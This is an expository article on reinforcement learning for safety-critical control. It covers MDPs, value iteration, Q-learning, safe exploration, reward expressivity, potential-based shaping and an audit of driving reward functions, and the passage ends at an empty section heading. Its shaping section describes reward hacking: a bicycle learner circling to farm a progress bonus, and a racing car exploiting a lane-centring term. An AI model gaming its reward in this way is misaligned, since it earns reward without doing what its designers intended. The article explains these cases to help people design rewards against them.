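# Reward Design and Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Control

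## Markov decision processes, planning and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller takes actions, receives a number that grades each result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. Researchers have applied it to board games, robot control, energy storage and automated driving. Unlike supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, reinforcement learning provides only a reward for the action taken, which does not show whether another action would have been better. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that this is why the controller must actively search for good behaviour.

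Control is safety-critical when a wrong action can kill or injure people or destroy equipment, as in flying an aircraft, running a chemical reactor or driving a car. The designer has to write a reward that leads the controller to behave as people want (reward design), and the controller has to learn without doing the damage that trial and error can do (safe exploration). Work on both problems starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model that came out of operations research in the 1950s.

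### The model

At each step of an MDP, the system is in some state $s$ and the controller takes an action $a$. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the controller receives a reward $r(s, a)$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) represents an MDP as a tuple of the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and a discount factor, usually written $\gamma$.

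The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. The state consists of sensor readings and a list of what is in the vat, the action sets a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is the rate at which the chemical comes out. The chapter treats a robot's motors and sensors as outside the controller, because the controller cannot change them at will. It also treats the calculation of the reward as outside the controller.

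"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters for the future. If a robot with worn brakes crashes more often, brake wear belongs in the state. When the sensors measure the state only partially or noisily, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP. The controller then has to act on its history of observations, or on the probabilities of the states the system might be in.

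A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. This sum is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return. The main reason for discounting is that many control tasks have no natural end, and without a discount their total reward can be infinite.

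The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state under policy $\pi$. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and every finite MDP has at least one.

### A delivery robot with two routes

A delivery robot might make one trip after another, by either a fast or a slow route. On the fast route it earns a reward of 10, but with probability 0.02 it crashes and earns nothing. On the slow route it earns 6 and never crashes.

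Suppose first that a crash ends the robot's working life but carries no penalty. In the model, the crashed robot enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is zero, so the only loss is the deliveries it will no longer make. The designer could instead have added a negative reward, as in the textbook's example of a can-collecting robot that loses 3 points each time it runs its battery flat and needs rescuing.

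A robot that always takes the fast route gets 10 and carries on with probability 0.98, so its value satisfies $V_{\text{fast}} = 0.98\,(10 + \gamma V_{\text{fast}})$. Solving this, and doing the same for the slow route, gives

$$V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{9.8}{1 - 0.98\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{slow}} = \frac{6}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | Fast route | Slow route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
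| 0.9 | 83 | 60 | fast |
| 0.95 | 142 | 120 | fast |
| 0.9694 | 196 | 196 | neither |
| 0.99 | 329 | 600 | slow |

The preferred route changes at a discount factor of about 0.969. Rewards and crash probability are the same in every row, so the change in preference comes only from the discount factor. In the formula for the fast route, $\gamma$ is multiplied by the survival probability 0.98, so the risk of a crash acts as a second discount. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about ten trips, and the chance of a crash within ten fast trips is 18 per cent. At 0.99 the horizon is about a hundred trips, over which the chance of a crash rises to 87 per cent.

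The same thing happens to any failure far enough in the future. A classic control exercise is to balance a pole on a moving cart. If the controller gets a reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, a fall one hundred steps away lowers the return by about 0.00003 at a discount factor of 0.9. A designer who picks the discount factor for mathematical convenience therefore also sets, perhaps without meaning to, how much the loss of a robot counts.

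### Planning with a known model

A planner has the transition probabilities and the rewards, and computes a good policy without taking a single action in the world. The basis for this is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state under optimal behaviour equals the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. There is one such equation per state, and for a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1 the system has exactly one solution. Once the planner has $V^*$, a one-step comparison finds the best action, because the later consequences are already inside the values of the next states. The working robot has only one state with a choice in it, and its equation is

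$$V^* = \max\{\,0.98\,(10 + \gamma V^*),\; 6 + \gamma V^*\}.$$

Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess $V_0$, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a shorter overview that shares the textbook's main title, explains that this works because each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The bound on the error therefore halves about every 7 sweeps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about every 69 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

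In practice the planner stops when a sweep changes the values by less than some threshold, and it can stop too early. With a discount factor of 0.99 and starting values of zero, the robot's first three sweeps give 9.8, 19.3 and 28.5. The fast route looks better through sweep 29, and the slow route looks better from sweep 30 on. A planner that stops once the change per sweep falls below 5 stops at sweep 24 and recommends the fast route, which is worth 329, when the slow one is worth 600. This happens because, starting from zero, the result of sweep $k$ is the best return available to a robot with $k$ trips left, and a robot with fewer than 30 trips left has little future reward to lose.

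Policy iteration is the main alternative. It fully evaluates one policy, switches to whichever actions look better given that policy's value, and repeats. Starting from the fast route with a discount factor of 0.99, the planner finds a value of 328.9. One slow trip followed by fast ones would give $6 + 0.99 \times 328.9$, about 332, so it switches to the slow route. That route is worth 600, and a single fast trip would lower this to 592, so the planner stops. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives both methods the same guarantee, an error of at most $\gamma^k$ times the starting error after $k$ rounds. Policy iteration can need far fewer rounds, as in the robot example, but each round takes more computation.

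Exact planning needs a correct model, a state with the Markov property and enough computing time. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, so a single sweep through them at a million states per second would take about three million years. For a physical plant, a correct model is often harder to obtain than enough computing time, because the engineer isn't given the model's parameters.

### Learning the same values from experience

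A reinforcement learner does without the transition probabilities. It acts, observes what follows, and uses the outcomes in place of the sum over next states. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the learner makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

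The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest step. The step size $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap the learner closes in each update.

Suppose the robot learns with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, and its estimate for the fast route has reached the true value of 83.05. A successful trip gives a new estimate of $10 + 0.9 \times 83.05 = 84.75$, so $Q$ rises by 0.17. A crash gives a new estimate of zero, so $Q$ falls by 8.3. It takes 49 deliveries to balance one crash, which is the average ratio on a route with a crash probability of 0.02. The estimate therefore stays accurate only if the robot keeps crashing. The robot has a 36 per cent chance of making fifty fast trips without a crash. Until its first crash, it receives only rewards of 10, and its estimate climbs towards 100. With a discount factor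 of 0.99, the estimate climbs towards 1,000, well above the slow route's 600, and the robot then wrongly ranks the fast route higher.

If the first crash ends the robot's working life, a single robot can never collect this information. From here on, the example assumes that the owner replaces a crashed robot at once and that no trip affects a later one. The fast route is then worth $0.98 \times 10 = 9.8$ per trip and the slow route 6, whatever the discount factor. When the robot crashes, the learner now loses only the reward for that delivery. If the crash itself matters, the problem has to include it, either as a penalty in the reward or as a separate limit on crashes. The limit makes the problem a constrained MDP.

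Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of comparing values. The designer writes the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often a neural network, and the learner changes the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. In the basic version, after a run with return $G$, the learner adds $\alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to the parameters for each action in the run, which makes those actions more probable in proportion to the return. Suppose the robot's policy has one parameter and currently picks each route half the time. A successful fast trip then moves the parameter by $5\alpha$ towards the fast route, a slow trip moves it by $3\alpha$ towards the slow one, and a crash, with a return of zero, leaves it unchanged. On average the policy drifts towards the fast route. These methods suit tasks with continuous actions,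 such as setting the voltage on a motor, because they don't need to search for the highest-valued action.

### Exploration

A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, and it can get stuck. Suppose the robot starts with both estimates at zero and averages the rewards it has seen on each route. Whichever route first yields a reward gets a positive estimate, the other stays at zero, and the robot never tries it. About half of such learners end up on the slow route and forgo 3.8 in reward on every later trip.

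Sutton and Barto measured the effect on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions, noisy rewards and no states. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The greedy method levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, against a best possible of about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems, because in the others its first samples of that action were poor and it never tried the action again. The usual remedy is the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, under which the learner picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the learner usually found the best action sooner than at 0.01, but it could never choose that action more than 91 per cent of the time because it kept picking at random. At 0.01 it improved more slowly but would eventually have performed better.

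Other rules direct the search at what is unfamiliar. One is to start with estimates that are far too high, so that every action the learner tries falls in its ranking and the untried ones come up next. Another is to add a bonus that shrinks with use. The learner picks the action with the largest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(a)$ is how often the learner has tried action $a$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. An action with few trials behind it gets a large bonus, and one that the learner has neglected for a long time slowly becomes attractive again.

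These rules do not account for danger. Random choice is as likely to pick a harmful action as a harmless one, and a bonus for unfamiliarity is largest where the learner has the least evidence that an action is harmless. Suppose a robot has settled on the slow route but still explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Half of its random choices are the fast route, so it takes that route on 5 per cent of all trips and crashes about once in a thousand trips for as long as $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1.

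### Safety after learning and safety during learning

Asking for a safe learning controller can mean asking that the final, deployed policy be safe, or that every policy the learner tries during training be safe as well. The second requirement is called safe exploration. A learner that meets it also ends with a safe policy, provided it deploys one of the policies it tried during training. However, a learner can end with a safe policy after trying unsafe ones.

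A small example in Sutton and Barto shows the difference between the two. A learner crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, and a step over the cliff gives $-100$ and returns the learner to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff edge. Q-learning finds the values for that path because its update uses the value of the best next action. But the learner explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so a random step sometimes takes it over the cliff. A related method called Sarsa instead uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next, including random ones. It settles on a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training than Q-learning.

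The path along the edge is safe in this grid once exploration is switched off, because every move goes exactly as commanded. Q-learning thus ends with a safe policy after unsafe training. Sarsa falls less often, but it is not a method of safe exploration either, since it learns to keep away from the cliff by falling off it. The designer also chose the penalty of 100, and the fall is undone at once. Early work on learning control likewise relied on failures that could be undone. In 1968 Michie and Chambers applied their learning controller, BOXES, to balancing a pole on a cart. It received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track, so all of its information came from failures. This was acceptable because a fallen pole can be stood up again, but learning to land an aircraft this way would destroy many aircraft.

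Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink suitably and the learner keeps updating every action in every state. Sutton and Barto call the second condition minimal, in the sense that any method guaranteed to find optimal behaviour in the general case must require it. A learner that may never take a dangerous action cannot meet this condition through its own trials. If the delivery robot were confined to the slow route, it would be safe from its first trip, but it would never find out how much reward the fast route gives or how often it ends in a crash. It would need to get that information from another source, such as a model, a simulator, the records of earlier trips or a person who knows the road.

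## What a reward function can express, and how shaping changes it

A learner ranks policies by the reward its designer wrote, whether it learns from trials, a simulator or old records. A designer who wants both safety and performance must combine them into one number per step, which is not possible for every goal.

### The reward hypothesis

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that a suitable reward exists for any task. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward that the learner receives. A designer who accepts this hypothesis must represent the reward as a single number at each step, add those numbers up over time, and compare policies by their average total.

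*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence and its associated abilities serve "the maximisation of reward". For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception, memory, motor control and even language to earn much reward. This claim is about the abilities that come from pursuing a reward, whereas Sutton's is about whether a reward can state the goal. Sutton's question matters more for safety, because a very able kitchen robot could still knock over a child if its reward counted only clean plates. Silver and colleagues are fairly optimistic on that question too, and write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and aversion to risk.

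*Reinforcement Learning* points out that whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Researchers have mainly tried interpreting a goal as either a choice among policies or a preference among outcomes.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learner, Bob. In the simplest case, the task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures the task if all acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. The reward must also be Markov, meaning it depends only on the present step.

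Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. A pumping station with a day shift and a night shift would be a case of this. To spread the wear, the designer wants one pump to run by day and the other by night, and doesn't mind which is which. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the rewards for running pump A or B by day, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the rewards by night. Over one day and night, the four policies earn

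$$\text{acceptable: } d_A + \gamma n_B,\;\; d_B + \gamma n_A \qquad\quad \text{unacceptable: } d_A + \gamma n_A,\;\; d_B + \gamma n_B.$$

Whatever the four rewards are, the two acceptable returns add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be higher than both of the others. If the state also includes the pump that ran last, a reward of 1 for every change of pump makes both acceptable returns higher than the unacceptable ones.

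Suppose instead that the designer forbids only one combination, running pump B on both shifts. If the other three policies all have the same value, the forbidden one has it too. The designer can rank the forbidden policy last by giving a slightly higher reward for pump A on each shift, but the learner will then run pump A day and night. A reward that rules out a dangerous combination can therefore create a preference among the safe ones that the designer did not have.

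Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs the transition probabilities. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that is right for one plant may need rewriting for another.

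In another experiment, a learner crosses a small grid that contains a goal and a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slip sideways. The two acceptable policies are extremely cautious: next to the fire, they never steer along the direct route and rely on slips to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies when trained on a reward from the algorithm. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that differed slightly from both and were not quite as cautious.

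### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from outcomes instead of policies. For them a goal is a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward and a discount factor can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

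- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
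- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor.

The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they guarantee a number for each whole history. With those four alone, the reward for a step might depend on everything that came before it. The fifth axiom allows the value $u$ of a history to be built up one step at a time. For a step $t$ followed by a history $h$,

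$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. An earlier step can shrink a later preference but can't reverse it. The pumping station breaks this axiom, since after pump A by day the designer wants B by night, and after B by day wants A.

Several common safety requirements violate the other axioms. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot allows at most a 1 per cent chance of a crash on a trip, and prefers any option within that budget to any option over it. The slow route (reward 6, no crashes) then beats the fast one (average reward 9.8, crash probability 2 per cent). Now suppose the robot first tosses a coin and stays in the depot on heads, for a reward of zero. The fast option's crash probability falls to 1 per cent, which is within budget, and it earns 4.9 on average against 3 for the slow one,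 so the preference reverses. The coin affects both options equally, so the reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make this argument about constrained MDPs in general, with their own two-step example. One could blame the budget for the reversal, because the fast route is no less dangerous when the robot takes it. Still, a designer who insists on such a budget can't always express it as a single reward.

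A single finite reward cannot give safety absolute priority, meaning that no gain in delivery speed justifies any probability of a death. Such a priority violates continuity, which requires some gamble between a fast delivery and a death to be exactly as good as a slow delivery. With a finite reward there is always such a gamble, because when the probability of death is small enough, the expected penalty is smaller than the reward for the time saved.

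Completeness is a problem when the designer has no view on how two harms compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable ends. A designer who can't say how an injured passenger compares with an injured pedestrian still has to fix a ratio between them once both enter the reward.

A controller may be unable to meet a requirement about risk if the state records too little of the past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the controller receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalises the variance of the total heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that doesn't see the first reward can't do this. As with the pumps, the designer can fix the problem by including more of the past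 in the state.

Adding information to the state does not help a designer who can't accept a fixed exchange rate between safety and performance, but using several reward signals can, because they can express goals that a single signal cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of reward signals characterises it. At the pumping station, one signal could count the use of pump A and another the use of pump B, with a minimum for each. A constrained MDP is similar in that it keeps cost separate from reward.

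### Why designers add shaping rewards

Even a reward that specifies the task correctly may be very hard to learn from. In many tasks, the learner receives a reward only at the end, when it reaches its goal. If that requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, it will succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. Until it first succeeds, every attempt earns zero reward and gives it no information about how to improve.

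Designers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. Abel and colleagues distinguish reward's role in defining the task from its role in providing "bread crumbs" that help the learner solve it. Shaping causes problems when the learner can get more reward from the bread crumbs than from completing the task.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The learner rode in circles, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest. This well-known case is an early example of reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

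### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the shaping reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer first assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which could for instance be higher for states closer to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

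$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

Each bracket's positive term cancels against the negative term of the next bracket. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first of these terms goes to zero as the run continues, and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the controller does. Every action value therefore shifts by an amount that depends only on the state:

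$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift is the same for all actions in a state, so the best action stays the best. The ranking of any two policies also stays the same.

If runs can end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return as a bonus for ending there. For example, if a designer gave a high potential to a spot near the goal and the run ended when the robot crashed there, the shaping would reward the crash.

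Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the MDP, only potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

### A loop of three states

A small version of the bicycle problem has three states, A, B and C, with C closest to the goal. The bicycle moves from A to B and from B to C. At C it can either ride into the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, or turn back to A. The discount factor is 0.9. A naive progress bonus adds 3 for every move towards the goal, including the last one. Potential-based shaping uses potentials of 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal.

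| | Task reward only | With progress bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Move from B to C | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Move from C back to A | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Move from C to the goal | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Return from C: ride to the goal | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Return from C: circle forever | 0 | 18.9 | −6 |

With the progress bonus, one lap starting at C earns $0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 3 = 5.13$. The next lap starts three steps later, so circling forever is worth $5.13/(1 - 0.729) = 18.9$, which is more than the 13 for reaching the goal. With potential-based shaping, the turn back to A earns $-6$, the negative of C's potential. One lap is therefore worth $-6 + 0.9 \times 2.7 + 0.81 \times 2.4 = -1.626$, and circling forever is worth $-6$. Reaching the goal is worth 10 more than circling, the same difference as under the task reward alone.

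A smaller bonus of 1 would have been harmless at this discount factor, because reaching the goal would be worth 11 and circling only 6.3. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same bonus makes circling worth 66. A designer who uses a naive bonus therefore has to tune it to both the task reward and the discount factor, whereas potentials of any size preserve the goal's lead of 10 over circling.

The factor $\gamma$ in front of the new state's potential is also necessary. If the designer leaves it out and uses potentials of 12 at B and 24 at C, circling from C is worth −12.8 and going to the goal is worth −14, so the bicycle circles again.

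### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem compares finished policies. It does not describe what the learner does before it gets there, and changing this is the whole purpose of shaping. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made the effect precise. Take one Q-learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with all estimates at zero, and another that receives only the task reward and starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. The bracketed term in the first learner's update is

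$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{shaped}}(s',a') - Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a).$$

Substituting $Q = Q_{\text{shaped}} + \Phi$ turns this into the second learner's ordinary update. The two learners therefore make the same updates when given the same experience, and they behave indistinguishably under a broad class of exploration rules.

Potential-based shaping is thus a first guess about which states are good, and the learner acts on that guess until experience corrects it. The guess need not be safe. In the cliff grid, a potential based on distance to the goal would draw the learner along the cliff edge, where a random step can take it over. Another potential might keep it away from the edge early in training. The optimal policy is the same with either potential, but the number of falls during training can be very different.

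The guarantee is also weaker for a learner that never reaches the best policy, as is common with neural networks and limited training time. Different potentials can then lead it to different policies, some of which may be less safe. Faster learning isn't certain either. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a test on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with standard shaping, but the results depended much less on the size of the shaping terms.

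Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the task reward is flawed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fast route is optimal for the delivery robot, and no choice of potential will change that. A designer might try to make the robot more careful by giving low potentials to states near a hazard, but the bonus for leaving those states would cancel the penalty for approaching them, after discounting. The shaping could make the robot avoid the hazard while it learns, but the designer would have to change the task reward to change which policy is best.

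## Testing a reward function for dangerous preferences

A designer can test a reward function before any learner trains on it. The simplest test is to take a few runs that people would easily rank, calculate the return of each by hand, and check whether the returns give the same ranking. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, and most failed.

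### An audit of 19 driving papers

The audit covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of these, Knox and colleagues set out the full reward function, usually after writing to the papers' authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

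| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | A run that people find clearly worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The learner earns reward through unwanted behaviour | One mild case |
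| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the learner behaved well | 8 of 8 author teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers |

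The shaping terms rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. These usually go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also applies when the car moves over to avoid an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the 13 papers with shaping were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. The mild loophole came from one of these eight, in which a racing car missed the best line because the reward favoured staying in the middle of the track.

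### A crash or a parked car

The audit checks the order of preference by comparing a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked, but seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could score gave the run with the crash a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world safety standards.

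The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed, and it deducts 2 points when the car is entirely in the wrong lane. Knox and colleagues assume a one-kilometre route, a speed of 60 km/h and a crash in the wrong lane that wrecks the car. On their reading of the formula, the reward deducts only 0.00002 points for the damage. A drive that ends in a crash after 500 metres therefore earns $500 + 3 - 2 = 501$ points, compared with 0 for the parked car. The crash loses the car about as many points as it gains from two metres of progress.

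A completed drive earns 1,003 under the same reward, and all nine rewards score a completed drive above a crash, so a learner that can drive without crashing still gains by doing so. The flaw matters when the learner can't drive safely, for example in thick fog, because the seven rewards give a higher score for setting off than for not driving, even if a crash halfway is certain.

These totals leave out the discounting that most of the ten papers applied during training. At a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash one minute ahead has 0.2 per cent of its undiscounted weight.

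The same kind of comparison can reveal less dramatic flaws. Suppose the reward is proportional to the fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always drops its passenger off halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues write that they would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

### Indifference points

A reward that ranks a parked car above a certain crash may still accept too much risk. To measure how much, the designer compares parking with a gamble that ends in a completed trip with probability $p$ and in a crash otherwise. The reward is indifferent between them when

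$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where $G$ is the return of each run. Solving for $p$ gives the indifference point:

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

If the car's actual chance of completing the trip is higher than this, driving has the higher expected return.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets a reward of 10 for a delivery, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. The indifference point is then $100/110$, or about 0.91, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a crash, even though the crash penalty is ten times the delivery reward. To lower that limit to one crash in 1,000 trips, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 9,990.

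The answer depends on the safe alternative. If the robot can also take the slow route for a certain reward of 6, the indifference point rises to $106/110$, and the fast route is worth taking only if it has fewer than about one crash in 28 trips. Its actual rate is one in 50, so the robot still takes it. If the only alternative is parking, with a penalty of 5 for lost time, the limit rises to about one crash in 7 trips. Penalizing delay therefore makes the robot accept a higher crash rate, even though the crash penalty hasn't changed.

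Two of the driving rewards in the audit ranked parking above crashing. One, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Waiting out the 20-second limit gives −1, a four-second crossing gives 0.8, and a crash halfway through gives −10.1. Waiting and trying to cross therefore have the same expected return when the probability of crossing safely is $9.1/10.9$, or 0.83. This allows one crash in six attempts, or one every 0.11 km on a path of about 20 metres. The other reward has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed, and it allows one collision every 1.02 km.

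For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between collisions reported to the police. As a very rough lower bound on what society accepts, they used legally drunk 16- to 17-year-olds, who are old enough to drive but forbidden to drive drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these drivers. The human figure leaves out unreported collisions and relies on a rough estimate of how much alcohol raises the risk, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

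A newer review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), suggests that the underlying problems have persisted. It sorts the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many of the rewards reviewed had one fixed collision penalty, so they penalised a slow bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine publications left out comfort, and two penalised hard braking, which can conflict with avoiding a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues also repeat a warning from Knox and colleagues about a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the penalty is 0.1 for each second of waiting and 100 for a crash, then after about 17 minutes the car has lost more reward by waiting than it would have lost by crashing at the start.

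### When a heavy penalty stops the learner from driving

One objection to these tests is that a reward strict enough to pass them may be impossible to learn from. An untrained agent crashes often, so under a heavy crash penalty it correctly learns that, at its current skill level, staying parked earns more reward than driving. It then gets no practice, so it never improves.

Suppose the delivery robot crashes on 30 per cent of its trips early in training. With a crash penalty of 100, a trip is worth $7 - 30 = -23$ on average, so parking is better. With a penalty of 10, a trip is worth $7 - 3 = 4$, so the robot keeps driving and can learn.

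Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward is part of the description of the task and should not depend on how well the learner currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating the lenient penalty as temporary shaping, in which the designer starts with a small collision penalty and raises it to its true value as the driving improves. If the robot crashes on only 5 per cent of its trips, a trip is worth 4.5 even with the full penalty of 100, so driving earns more than stopping. The shaping ends when the penalty reaches its true value, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

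This answers the objection for the final policy, but a learner with a light penalty will crash while it practises, so the method suits a simulator better than a real road. Knox and colleagues also leave showing that learning from a strict reward works in practice to future research.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

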